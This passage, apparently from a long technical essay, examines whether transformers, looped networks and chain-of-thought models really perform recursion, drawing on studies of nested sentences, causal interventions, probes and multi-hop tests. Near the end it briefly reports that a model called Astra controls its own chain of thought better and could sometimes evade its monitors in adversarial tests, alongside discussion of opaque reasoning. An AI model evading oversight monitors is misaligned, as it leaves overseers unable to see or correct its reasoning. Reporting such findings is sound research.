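*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without written reasoning, on sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Its 9,720 questions cover every person or thing in each sentence and range from who did what to which events led to an action. Accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. The models already missed about a fifth of the questions at one level, so nesting was not their only difficulty. The questions about chains of events also need longer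 answers as the sentences get deeper.

To test whether the models followed the grammar or guessed from general knowledge, Madhusudan and colleagues included implausible sentences, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Plausibility made little difference at one or two levels of nesting. From three levels on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine points at six levels. This suggests that as the nesting deepened, the models relied more on guesses about what usually happens. But the implausible sentences often used different nouns and odder verbs ("echolocated at", for example), so unfamiliar wording may account for part of the gap.

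The researchers also tested 24 people on sentences with up to four levels. Plausibility helped them at some levels and hurt them at others, but with three people per sentence, that comparison is weak evidence.

These experiments suggest that people and transformers have different limits. They don't support the claim that people handle nested sentences well and transformers don't. Amouyal and colleagues propose that models do well on centre-embedding because it strains working memory, and models have more of it than people. On sentences that first lead a reader into a wrong interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", GPT-5 scored only 46.8% on average at its low reasoning setting. Amouyal and colleagues have not yet tested the working-memory explanation, but it fits what is known about the architecture, in which earlier words stay available while the number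 of serial steps is fixed.

Ziv and colleagues argue that language models have no counterpart to the human distinction between competence and performance, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how the models handle centre-embedding. The claim about time is nearly true by design for a single forward pass, which cannot run for longer. It is less convincing for models that can write out their reasoning, though the extra steps help only some of them. When Amouyal and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen models, accuracy on the double centre-embedded sentences rose by 35, 33 and 20 points in the versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but fell by 4 points in the 14-billion version and by 27 in the smallest model.

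Ziv and colleagues also object that a language model provides probabilities but no separate judgement of whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Mengkai Wang found that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences by probability but did not reproduce people's categorical judgements. This is evidence that models and speakers differ, but it does not show how either processes the embedding.

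### Where the dispute becomes one about words

Defenders of transformers are right that failure at some depth is not enough to disqualify a system, since that standard would also disqualify every laptop and every person. Their critics are right that the limits differ in kind. A laptop can run the same program for longer, while a forward pass can't. This difference would remain even if transformers outscored people on every nested sentence tested.

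Neither point settles what to call a network that computes the real intermediate steps of a problem up to five levels deep but cannot reach a sixth. This is recursion under the permissive definition, but not under the moderate one if each step depends on separate weights. Further experiments on the network could not show which definition is correct.

If human grammar itself stops at about three levels, then people do not process nested sentences recursively in the strict sense either. Anyone who sides with Karlsson, or with Rumelhart and McClelland, has to accept this consequence of the strict definition. Deduction is a clearer case. A person who forgets where they are in the chain of rules from A to Z can write down each conclusion and apply modus ponens to the next rule. The person then doesn't have to hold the conclusions in memory, and applies modus ponens at Y the same way as at A.

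## When evidence from inside a network justifies naming its algorithm

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for a system that processes information. The function is what the system computes, such as the sum of two numbers. The algorithm is how the system represents the numbers and which steps it takes to reach the sum. The physical realisation is the parts that carry out those steps, such as gears, transistors or brain cells. A mechanical cash register and a person with a pencil compute the same function with different parts, and they may or may not use the same algorithm.

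When "recursion" describes a process, it names a kind of algorithm. Correct outputs show only which function a network computes on the tested inputs. Even with a complete list of the network's weights, researchers still have to work out what steps it carries out.

An algorithm can also be described in more or less detail. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues point out that one could rewrite the short recursive program for adding one to a binary number as a loop with a stack, and then as instructions for a Turing machine. All three versions give the same answers, but the recursion is much harder to see in the Turing machine's instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their trained networks as abstract state machines, which represent an algorithm as rules of the form "if this condition holds, update the state like this". The researcher chooses what counts as the state, such as the tokens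 written so far or the numbers in a single layer. Anyone who calls a network recursive should likewise specify what they count as one step.

### Too many answers to store

Correct answers can still be evidence of a procedure when there are too many to store. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses this idea against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent replies to Chinese messages by following a book. Levesque imagines a simpler Summation Room, where each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and the person inside cannot add. The person looks up the sum in Book A, which has an entry for every possible list, so Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that they are not adding. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque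 considered the largest anyone could build, would contain a randomly chosen list only once in 10¹⁸⁰ attempts.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and has a table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying digits. Levesque holds that someone who memorises Book B really learns to add, even without realising that the symbols stand for numbers. Since no table could hold all the sums, he argues, a person who reliably gives the right ones must be taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and combining the results.

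The same reasoning applies to networks. The nested plans in the depth experiments contained 48 subgoals of eight types. Even if the brackets always opened and closed in the same places, there would be 8⁴⁸ (about 2 × 10⁴³) ways to assign the types. A network that solves over 90% of such plans at its training depths can't have stored an answer for each one, so it must have some compact procedure.

A network's small size doesn't show which compact procedure it has. Levesque describes several procedures for the Summation Room and calls them all addition. Book D works through the numbers two digits at a time with a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, and Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. He also counts as multiplication a method published in 1962 that takes on the order of n^1.58 operations for n-digit numbers, instead of the n² of the school method. "Addition"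 and "multiplication" mainly name functions, but "recursion" is supposed to distinguish between ways of computing the same function. One bracket-matching network might remove matched pairs layer by layer, while another might look up the last opening bracket at the current depth. Both are far too small to be tables, so we can't tell from size which of them a trained network resembles.

Levesque's argument also depends on the procedure being easy to extend. Strictly, he says, a person with Book B knows only how to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He calls it a "courtesy" to say that they can add, because one more page would let them handle lists of any length. This courtesy is harder to justify for the networks trained on nested plans. Their procedures were compact but failed a few levels beyond the training depth, and nobody has shown that a small change would extend them.

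The tasks also differ in how easily a model can guess the answer. A sum of up to twelve digits is almost impossible to guess, but a Boolean expression has only two possible values, so a compact trick such as counting rules can score well above chance. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asks what to make of "cheap tricks" that produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He argues that the science of AI should study the behaviour itself, what it depends on and how a system can achieve it. For a trained network, that requires examining its internal computation.

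### Testing one inner result

Causal abstraction defines what it takes for a network to carry out a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Researchers match each variable to part of the network's internal state, then change that part and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

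The expression NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) has the form NOT(p AND (q OR r)). Evaluating it from the inside out takes three steps:

```
u = q OR r
v = p AND u
answer = NOT v
```

Suppose researchers think a vector in the middle of the network holds u, the value of the inner bracket. They can test this by copying the vector from a run on one expression into a run on another. The table compares what should happen if the vector holds u with what should happen if it already holds the final answer.

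| Expression | Vector copied from | Output if the vector holds u | Output if it holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) | NOT(1 AND (0 OR 0)) | 1 | 1 |
| NOT(1 AND (0 OR 0)) | NOT(0 AND (0 OR 1)) | 0 | 1 |
| NOT(0 AND (0 OR 1)) | NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the output should change from 0 to 1 either way, so the change shows that the vector matters but not what it holds. In the second row, both expressions originally equal 1. If the vector holds u, copying it changes u from 0 to 1, and the output becomes NOT(1 AND 1), which is 0. No other value compared in the table would produce that result. In the third row, the two expressions have the same u, so the output should stay at 1 even though their answers differ.

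Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This number needs a baseline. The eight expressions of the form above give 64 ways to choose one expression to evaluate and one to copy from. Swapping a vector with no influence on the output would leave every answer unchanged, yet the answer would match the prediction for u in 52 of the 64 cases (81%), because u makes no difference when p is 0 and two expressions often have the same u. A score of 85% on randomly chosen swaps would therefore be weak evidence. Swaps like those in the last two rows of the table are more informative because competing descriptions predict different outputs for them.

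Even a perfect score for u would not show that the network evaluates the whole expression from the inside out. A network that combines levels could reduce "NOT(1 AND ...)" to a single "flip" while computing u, then apply it to u. It would pass every test on u without computing v. To support the inside-out description, researchers would also have to find v inside the network and show that changing u changes v, and that changing v changes the answer but not u.

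Causal abstraction is also limited as a test for recursion because the graphs in Sutter and colleagues' definition contain no loops. Researchers must unroll a recursive program to some depth before comparing it with a network. A loop that runs eight times then has the same graph as a program with eight separate copies of the same step. Interventions can show that a network goes through the steps in order, but even a perfect match with this graph doesn't show that one stored rule produces them.

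### When the mapping does the work

In the example, a single vector held only u. Real networks often spread a variable over many numbers and mix it with other information, so researchers train a mapping to separate it out. The mapping is usually linear, typically a rotation that gathers the variable's information into a few coordinates. Researchers swap those coordinates between runs and rotate the vector back.

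The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues prove that without linearity or a similar restriction, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. Each layer of the network must keep enough information to distinguish all the inputs, and for every output, each layer must have a possible vector that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

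An unrestricted mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the input from a layer's vector and compute the algorithm's variables from that input. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's output and produce a vector that makes the network give the same output. A network that evaluates Boolean expressions by combining levels would then match the inside-out algorithm perfectly. Chalmers addressed a similar problem for physical systems, where a loose enough standard would let a rock implement any finite automaton.

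Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible mappings. In one task, a small three-layer network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. The proposed algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear mappings, the match between algorithm and network became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two equalities are no longer available there. With flexible mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% on networks whose weights were still random.

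The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver's name came first or second and outputs the other name. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still match the algorithm to them. They could also match it perfectly to models of every size before any training. The untrained models had random weights and could not do the task, so the procedure must have come from the mapping used to match them to the algorithm.

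In practice, not every algorithm matched. Another proposed algorithm for the equality task copies one of the four vectors and then computes the answer in a single step. Its match stayed at around 50% even with flexible mappings, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that the mappings they used were not powerful enough. The theorem concerns what an unlimited mapping could do, so it does not make every successful intervention meaningless.

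One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can compute much less of the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model tested, the match under a linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, whereas the most flexible mapping matched well from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear mappings but say they cannot justify the preference formally. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. A linear mapping can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

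Researchers can also test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, and the match did not hold. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which fits particular examples without capturing a general pattern. Researchers can also run the same procedure on a network with random weights. A similar score there would show how much the mapping can achieve on an untrained network.

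Some experiments avoid the problem by not training a mapping. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the complete outputs of attention heads between trees that shared a node, so no flexible mapping could have climbed the tree for the network. Their evidence for step-by-step search is therefore stronger than a similar score from a trained non-linear mapping would be.

### Two procedures in one network

Vompa and Tammet cite the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an obstacle to tracing causes in their own networks, which answer questions about chains of rules. They instead use a probe that needs no training. It rotates the vectors from a middle layer to line up with those at the output, then reads off whether the network treats a proposition as provable. A rotation changes the direction of vectors without combining facts and rules, so the probe is unlikely to be carrying out the deduction itself.

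The probe can help distinguish forward chaining from joining rules. In the chain from A to C, forward chaining must establish B first, whereas joining the rules gives "A implies C", which leads to C without marking B as provable. The probe identified provable propositions throughout the problem, including intermediate ones such as B, more accurately in networks with more layers, as one would expect from forward chaining.

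But the number of layers the answer took to settle, described earlier, fits forward chaining only when rules have three premises. When each rule has one premise, it fits the joining of rules. If the network mixes the two procedures, as Vompa and Tammet suggest, the claim that it performs forward chaining could be true for only some inputs, and researchers would have to name the algorithm separately for each kind of problem.

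The evidence doesn't yet show that the network uses what the probe found. An intervention could test this by changing the network's internal state so that it represents B as unprovable. If C depends on B alone and the network uses forward chaining, its answer about C should change to unprovable too. If the network has already combined the rules into one that bypasses B, its answer about C should stay the same.

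### Misleading attention patterns and weights

An attention pattern shows how much weight each position gives to the others, and is easier to obtain than a causal test. In the networks studied by Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, a layer attends to the bracket that would be on top of a stack. This suggests that the network simulates a stack, but does not by itself establish it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that such patterns are not typical. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting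 weights. On one test string, the average difference between networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether they received position information, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. Suppose a network must predict the next closing bracket after the string ([(). Its first layer represents each bracket by its type and depth. The second layer averages these vectors, and the network can learn vectors that cancel out for matching brackets. The inner round pair then disappears from the average, leaving a round bracket at depth one and a square bracket at depth two. The feed-forward part can identify the square bracket as the deepest one left, so the next closing bracket must be square. The average contains the same information as a stack, but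 the attention pattern doesn't show it. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed in this way, accuracy was above 99%.

Attention can also look recursive when the algorithm is not. In networks that add one to a binary number, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues found what they called a "recursion head" in the last layer. Its attention changed around the part of the number where recursive calls would happen. Their later interventions on digits and positions showed that the networks used the non-recursive shortcuts described earlier.

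Looking at weights in isolation can also mislead. Wen and colleagues prove that setting different weights to zero in a large enough random network can produce two networks that compute very different functions, even though any chosen weight matrix is the same in both. Finding the same matrix in two layers therefore doesn't show that the layers apply the same rule. A useful comparison has to cover the whole mechanism and test what it does, as the proposed swap of the path-finder's attention heads would.

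These results count against conclusions drawn from one component at a time. Wen and colleagues say the results do not contradict research that reconstructs a whole circuit. The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Based on their analysis, the researchers added a training penalty for matching pairs that failed to cancel out, and accuracy on these strings improved. Using a description to improve a network is a harder test of that description than checking whether it fits the network's attention patterns.

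### Predictions outside the training range

A description can fit a network's behaviour on familiar inputs and still be wrong about more deeply nested ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket languages and other tasks, then simplified their internal vectors, for instance by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most. The simplified networks matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on unfamiliar ones, such as deeper nesting. The original network sometimes handled the new inputs when the simplified version failed, but in other cases the simplified version did better.

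A simplified version of a network may generalise better than the network and suggest a recursive rule that the network doesn't have, or generalise worse and hide a rule that it does have. Researchers therefore need to check the simplified version against the network at depths they did not use to develop it.

A test is most informative when competing descriptions of a network's algorithm predict different results. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues' network failed on binary numbers made up only of 1s, where the recursive procedure would have succeeded. That failure is therefore better evidence for the shortcut than thousands of correct answers on numbers where both procedures would succeed.

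Internal tests on deep problems could also show why a network fails. Suppose researchers train a linear mapping to find the intermediate results of expressions up to three levels deep, then apply it unchanged to expressions eight levels deep. If the network has a general method but too few layers, the mapping should find correct results for the inner levels and none for the outer ones. If the network learned a method only for its training depths, the results should become wrong at unfamiliar depths even when layers remain. If the mapping kept working at each new level, that would also suggest that the network represents results in the same format throughout, which it would need to apply a single rule repeatedly.

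### Which evidence supports which claim

This section distinguishes four claims of increasing strength. A network "represents nesting" if its internal vectors contain information such as the current depth or the value of an inner bracket. It "applies a rule in steps" if it computes the inner results in order and uses each one to compute the next. It "reuses one rule" if a single stored rule carries out all those steps. Whether it "performs recursion" depends on the definition of recursion.

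| Evidence | "Represents nesting" | "Applies a rule in steps" | "Reuses one rule" | "Recursion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, but the network may not use the information | Only a hint, if results appear in the right order | No | No |
| Intervention | Yes, and shows that the output depends on it | Yes, if it covers each step and the links between them | No, since separate copies can pass | Permissive definition, with correct answers |
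| Weight comparison | No | No | Yes, if the layers share weights and interventions show that they apply the rule; otherwise only copies | Moderate definition, with interventions |
| Depth test | No, since other methods may succeed | No, since a formula may succeed | Indirect support | Strict definition, only with the other evidence and added resources |

Interventions can support every step of a description without settling the question of reuse, which remains open for the path-finding transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied.

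Negative results need similar care. If a linear probe can't find the value of an inner bracket, the network may never compute it, or may store it in a form the probe can't read. An intervention can fail because researchers changed the wrong vector, or because the network keeps a second copy elsewhere. The case against a step-by-step description is stronger when researchers also identify the method the network uses instead, as Zhang, Tigges and colleagues did for binary numbers.

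## Which system the label describes: one pass, a looped network, or written-out reasoning

A language model can find the value of NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)) in several ways. It can give the answer as its first token, or run some of its layers more than once before producing that token. It can also write down the values of the inner brackets before the answer, or pass an inner bracket to a fresh copy of itself and wait for the result. People call all of these "the model", but a different system computes the answer in each case, and the results of the four tests can differ between them.

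### Answers without written steps

To measure what a model can do without chain of thought, researchers stop it from writing any reasoning and score only its answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends research by Ryan Greenblatt. In it, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to answer questions that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

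Minutes of human work do not translate directly into serial steps. Someone may spend three minutes on twenty independent sums, and a layer could work on all twenty at once. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, needed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens, but written reasoning can also contain independent steps and false starts.

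Ward and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning. The horizon in that study doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as in their own study. They explain the difference by saying that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in a single pass. If so, the claim that models have become much better at deduction applies mainly to models that write out their reasoning.

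Questions with several hops come closer to measuring the number of serial steps. In September 2026, Subramani posted a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. He told them to give the answer in their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model must work out first.

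| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each model made 50 attempts at the two middle versions and 20 at the others. Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube made no clear difference to Astra, which gave 31 correct answers instead of 35. When Astra also had to find Einstein's birthplace, it gave only 4 correct answers out of 20. The birthplace is well known, so the drop probably comes from the longer chain, not from a gap in the model's knowledge. But repeated attempts at one question show how reliable a model is on that question, and are weak evidence about six-step questions in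 general.

Subramani wrote 24 prompts, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. He calls the study unsystematic, but roughly estimates that Astra can do four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Early evidence suggested that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought was 30 minutes. Yet Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the factual questions that Astra often got wrong, which is another reason not to treat minutes as reasoning steps. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

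Astra may not have gone through every step. The words "Danube", "capital" and "airport" might be enough to suggest the inventor, just as the answer to a four-hop question was sometimes available in Llama 3 before the entities that led to it. Subramani considers such a shortcut unlikely for most of his questions. To settle this, someone would have to intervene on Astra's internal vectors, which outsiders cannot do without access to its weights.

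Smaller models can fail at much simpler chains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them before any further training for reasoning or conversation. In his two-hop task, three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. The model is then asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

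The same transformers found a single birth year across 500 tokens of other text with at least 99.5% accuracy. The largest had 32 layers, far more than two lookups should need. Allen-Zhu sums up a recurring lesson of his experiments as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", and recommends adding examples of reasoning to the training data early on. His results don't conflict with Subramani's, since they concern very different models, but both show that the number of layers is a poor guide to what one pass achieves.

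### How much can happen between written tokens

Astra's scores are evidence about fixed-depth transformers only if Astra is one. In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", or looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, treats it as fact that part of the model is looped, but OpenAI has not officially confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the "depth of the computation graph" for its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He promised more details of the architecture later.

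Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks that Astra very probably uses some looping, but adds that Pachocki's remark would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn paraphrases Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers as saying that the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would nearly confirm that Astra uses looping, but Pachocki does not mention looping in his published remarks, and neither does OpenAI in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch. The reports of looping in Astra are therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

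Pachocki's figure is close to what Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) call opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without passing through steps that people can interpret, such as written text. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this depth, however long the text is.

Looping a network's layers raises the limit on serial computation per pass without adding weights. Raschka describes two small looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer computations per pass, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192. The full-bandwidth transformer instead combines the final vector from one token with the token itself and uses the result as input to the next pass. Computation can then continue from token to token without going through the text, so opaque serial depth grows with the length of the reply.

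Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, and a model may not use all of it. Allen-Zhu's 32-layer transformers were deep enough for two lookups but usually didn't make them, so greater depth alone would not explain Astra's better scores. Subramani suspects that looping helps because a second run gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Better training could also have put copies of more facts in the upper layers. Astra and Sol may differ in many ways besides looping, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

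### Networks that run the same layers again

In the earlier controlled experiments on two-hop recall, running one block of layers twice let a network combine facts it had never combined in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, by Kohli and colleagues, tests whether running the block more times allows more hops.

The first experiment used two-hop questions and a block of four layers, run once, twice, four times or eight times. As in that earlier work, 5% of the facts in the training data never appeared in a combination. On questions that combined two of these facts, the network that ran its block once failed completely, and so did an ordinary transformer with eight separate layers, which performs as many layer computations as the four-layer block run twice. The networks that ran the block more than once succeeded. The eight-layer network's failure shows that depth alone was not enough and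 that sharing weights made the difference.

The network also learned the task faster with more runs, needing about 2,000 passes through its training data with four runs, compared with 7,000 with two. It succeeded with the held-back facts only long after it had memorised its training data and learned to make new combinations of the other facts. Kohli and colleagues also patched vectors inside the networks. In the eight-layer transformer, the bridge entity became readable only from about layer 7 when the facts were held back, too late for a second lookup. In the looped network, every layer of the first run at the bridge's position affected the answer, and the next run could reuse the same stored facts.

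To study longer chains, the researchers first had to remove a shortcut. Networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop problems, but when the researchers replaced vectors during a 60-hop problem, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. This can happen when a chain ends with "country" and then "continent", for example, because it has only a few possible answers wherever it starts. In the new data, every relation was a one-to-one mapping among 200 entities, so two starting points could never lead to the same answer through the same relations. The network therefore needed the whole chain.

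Training started with single facts and two-hop questions, and added another hop whenever accuracy on unseen questions reached 95%. One network took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn up to four hops, but then needed very few more steps to reach 19. One would expect this if the hard part was finding a rule that also applied to longer chains.

To compare the networks fairly, Kohli and colleagues then trained several of them on the same questions of up to 12 hops. With no more runs than in training, the networks struggled with longer questions. With more runs and no change to the weights, they went further:

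| Runs of the block during training | Longest chains solved with extra runs |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hops |
| 8 | 19 hops |
| Varying between 2 and 8 | 19 hops |

These looped networks pass this test of extension over a limited range, unlike the ordinary transformers in the same study. In the main experiments, however, looped networks that had run their block four times or fewer in training gained nothing from extra runs.

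Extra runs eventually made answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call "overthinking". The margin between the score of the correct entity and that of the highest-scoring wrong one rose with each run up to a peak and then fell, and the peak was lower for longer chains. A laptop with more memory than it needs still computes a factorial correctly, but these networks have to stop at about the right time. Varying the number of runs in training made the decline much slower.

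The results also depended on the block's starting weights. In the main experiments, the researchers set some of these weights to zero at first, so that a run initially left the vectors unchanged. Networks that started this way and trained with a varying number of runs did well in all three repetitions. The researchers also trained five networks from ordinary random weights, changing only the random seed. Two were stable, but only one of those solved longer chains with extra runs. The other three improved to varying degrees with extra runs but then got worse.

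A looped network also needs a rule for when to stop. Kohli and colleagues stopped a network when its prediction hardly changed between runs and was confident enough. An earlier rule that checked only for change often stopped it too soon. With both conditions, the network ran more times on longer chains, so the number of steps depended on the problem. The whole system resembles the accumulator program for factorials because it keeps its state in one vector per position, updates these vectors with fixed weights, and tests whether to stop. In Abelson and Sussman's terms this is an iterative process, unless the vectors also hold deferred operations, which nobody has shown.

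A looped network doesn't necessarily use more steps on harder problems. Nanbeige always runs its layers twice. Ouro has a learned mechanism for choosing when to stop, but Raschka notes that the released code computes all four runs before it selects an output. Both models reuse their weights, but in normal use neither can go beyond its fixed number of runs, much like the unrolled factorial program with its eight copies.

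A looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained in 2025, is more flexible because the user can choose to run its four shared layers 8, 32 or 64 times. These layers sit between two initial and two final ones. According to Raschka, the model's accuracy on everyday sentence completion levels off after about eight runs, while mathematics and programming problems benefit from more. This suggests that extra runs help with problems that need several steps, but it doesn't show what the steps are. Kohli and colleagues cite a study that applied the logit lens to this model and found little sign of step-by-step reasoning between its runs.

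### Text as a tape and as a stack

Looping only adds computation before each token, so it is a separate choice from chain of thought, and one model can use both. Kahn describes a looped transformer as producing no natural language except its final answer, but Raschka points out that such a model can still write out its reasoning.

Chain of thought adds serial steps because each written token can influence the early layers of the next pass. If a 48-layer network writes 200 tokens, a computation can go through up to 9,600 layers in sequence. But the connection between passes is narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* contrasts the vectors that pass between layers, which are thousands of numbers long, with the few letters of text that a model must turn them into before it can start the next pass.

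In idealised models, this narrow connection is enough for any computation a Turing machine can perform. The network can write one entry for each step of the machine, recording the symbol it writes, the direction it moves and its new state. To produce the next entry, the network adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks for the last entry written at that position. Each entry takes a fixed amount of work, and the text keeps growing as long as the machine runs. The proofs assume that the text can have any length and that the network's numbers are precise enough to find the right entry. They show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them.

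Text can also serve as a stack, even though a model only adds to it and never erases anything. Suppose a model computes the factorial of 4 by writing this:

```
call 4
call 3
call 2
call 1
return 1
return 2
return 6
return 24
```

To write "return 6", the model needs the last value returned, which is 2, and the most recent call that hasn't returned, which is "call 3". Finding that call is the same task as finding the last unmatched opening bracket, which the bracket predictor by Yao and colleagues does in two layers. While the model works on the smaller factorials, "call 4" and "call 3" stay in the text as unfinished multiplications, so the system is recursive even in Abelson and Sussman's narrow sense. If the model wrote only a counter and a running product, the process would be iterative, and a reader could tell the difference from the text.

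A model's written steps are good evidence only if its answer depends on them. If a model is computing the factorial of 4 and someone changes "return 6" to "return 7", the next line should be "return 28". A model that still writes 24 has probably remembered the answer and not used the earlier lines. Raschka warns that written reasoning need not faithfully describe everything that happens inside a model. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its own chain of thought, and that in adversarial tests Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor it. Researchers therefore need to test a model's written steps by changing them, just as they need to with its vectors.

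Real systems limit the length of the text, much as a laptop limits the size of its stack. If each entry in the example took ten tokens, the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 accepts would hold about 200 entries, enough for a hundred nested calls. What a system discards when it runs out of room also matters. Kahn describes a method called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but drops many of those in between. This would preserve a running product, whose latest value is always near the end, but it might lose part of a stack, because it drops the oldest unfinished calls first, before the model has returned to them.

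Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand. Models that write out their reasoning can do better by checking their work. In an example from Raschka, a model looking for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21 tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and then finds 3 and 7. Such checks help only when the model can detect the mistake, and a wrong value in the middle of a long derivation may look like a correct one.

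Writing out steps can let a trained network solve problems that require deeper reasoning than those it was trained on, as it did with Vompa and Tammet's rule problems. The network uses the same weights for every token, so it can apply one stored rule at each step.

### Calls to a fresh copy

Researchers have also proposed systems in which a model delegates subproblems to fresh contexts, meaning new texts that contain only what the subproblem requires. For NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)), such a system could work like this:

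1. The model receives the whole expression and writes a request for the value of 1 AND (0 OR 1).
2. The surrounding program sets this text aside and runs the same model on a new text that contains only the request.
3. The model now asks for the value of 0 OR 1, so the program sets the second text aside as well and starts a third.
4. The third text ends with the answer 1. The program inserts it into the second text, where the model works out 1 AND 1. The program passes that result, 1, back to the first text, and the model answers 0.

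The unfinished texts form a stack, which the program keeps outside the model's context. Each text needs room only for its own question, its working and the results it receives, so the model doesn't have to search through the working of other calls. The total memory still grows with the number of unfinished calls. A wrong value can still corrupt every answer that depends on it, and a fresh copy cannot use a fact that the caller left out. If the model passes on its own question unchanged, the next copy may do the same, and the calls may never end. Structural recursion avoids this by allowing calls only on smaller items.

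The table applies the four tests to the systems in this section.

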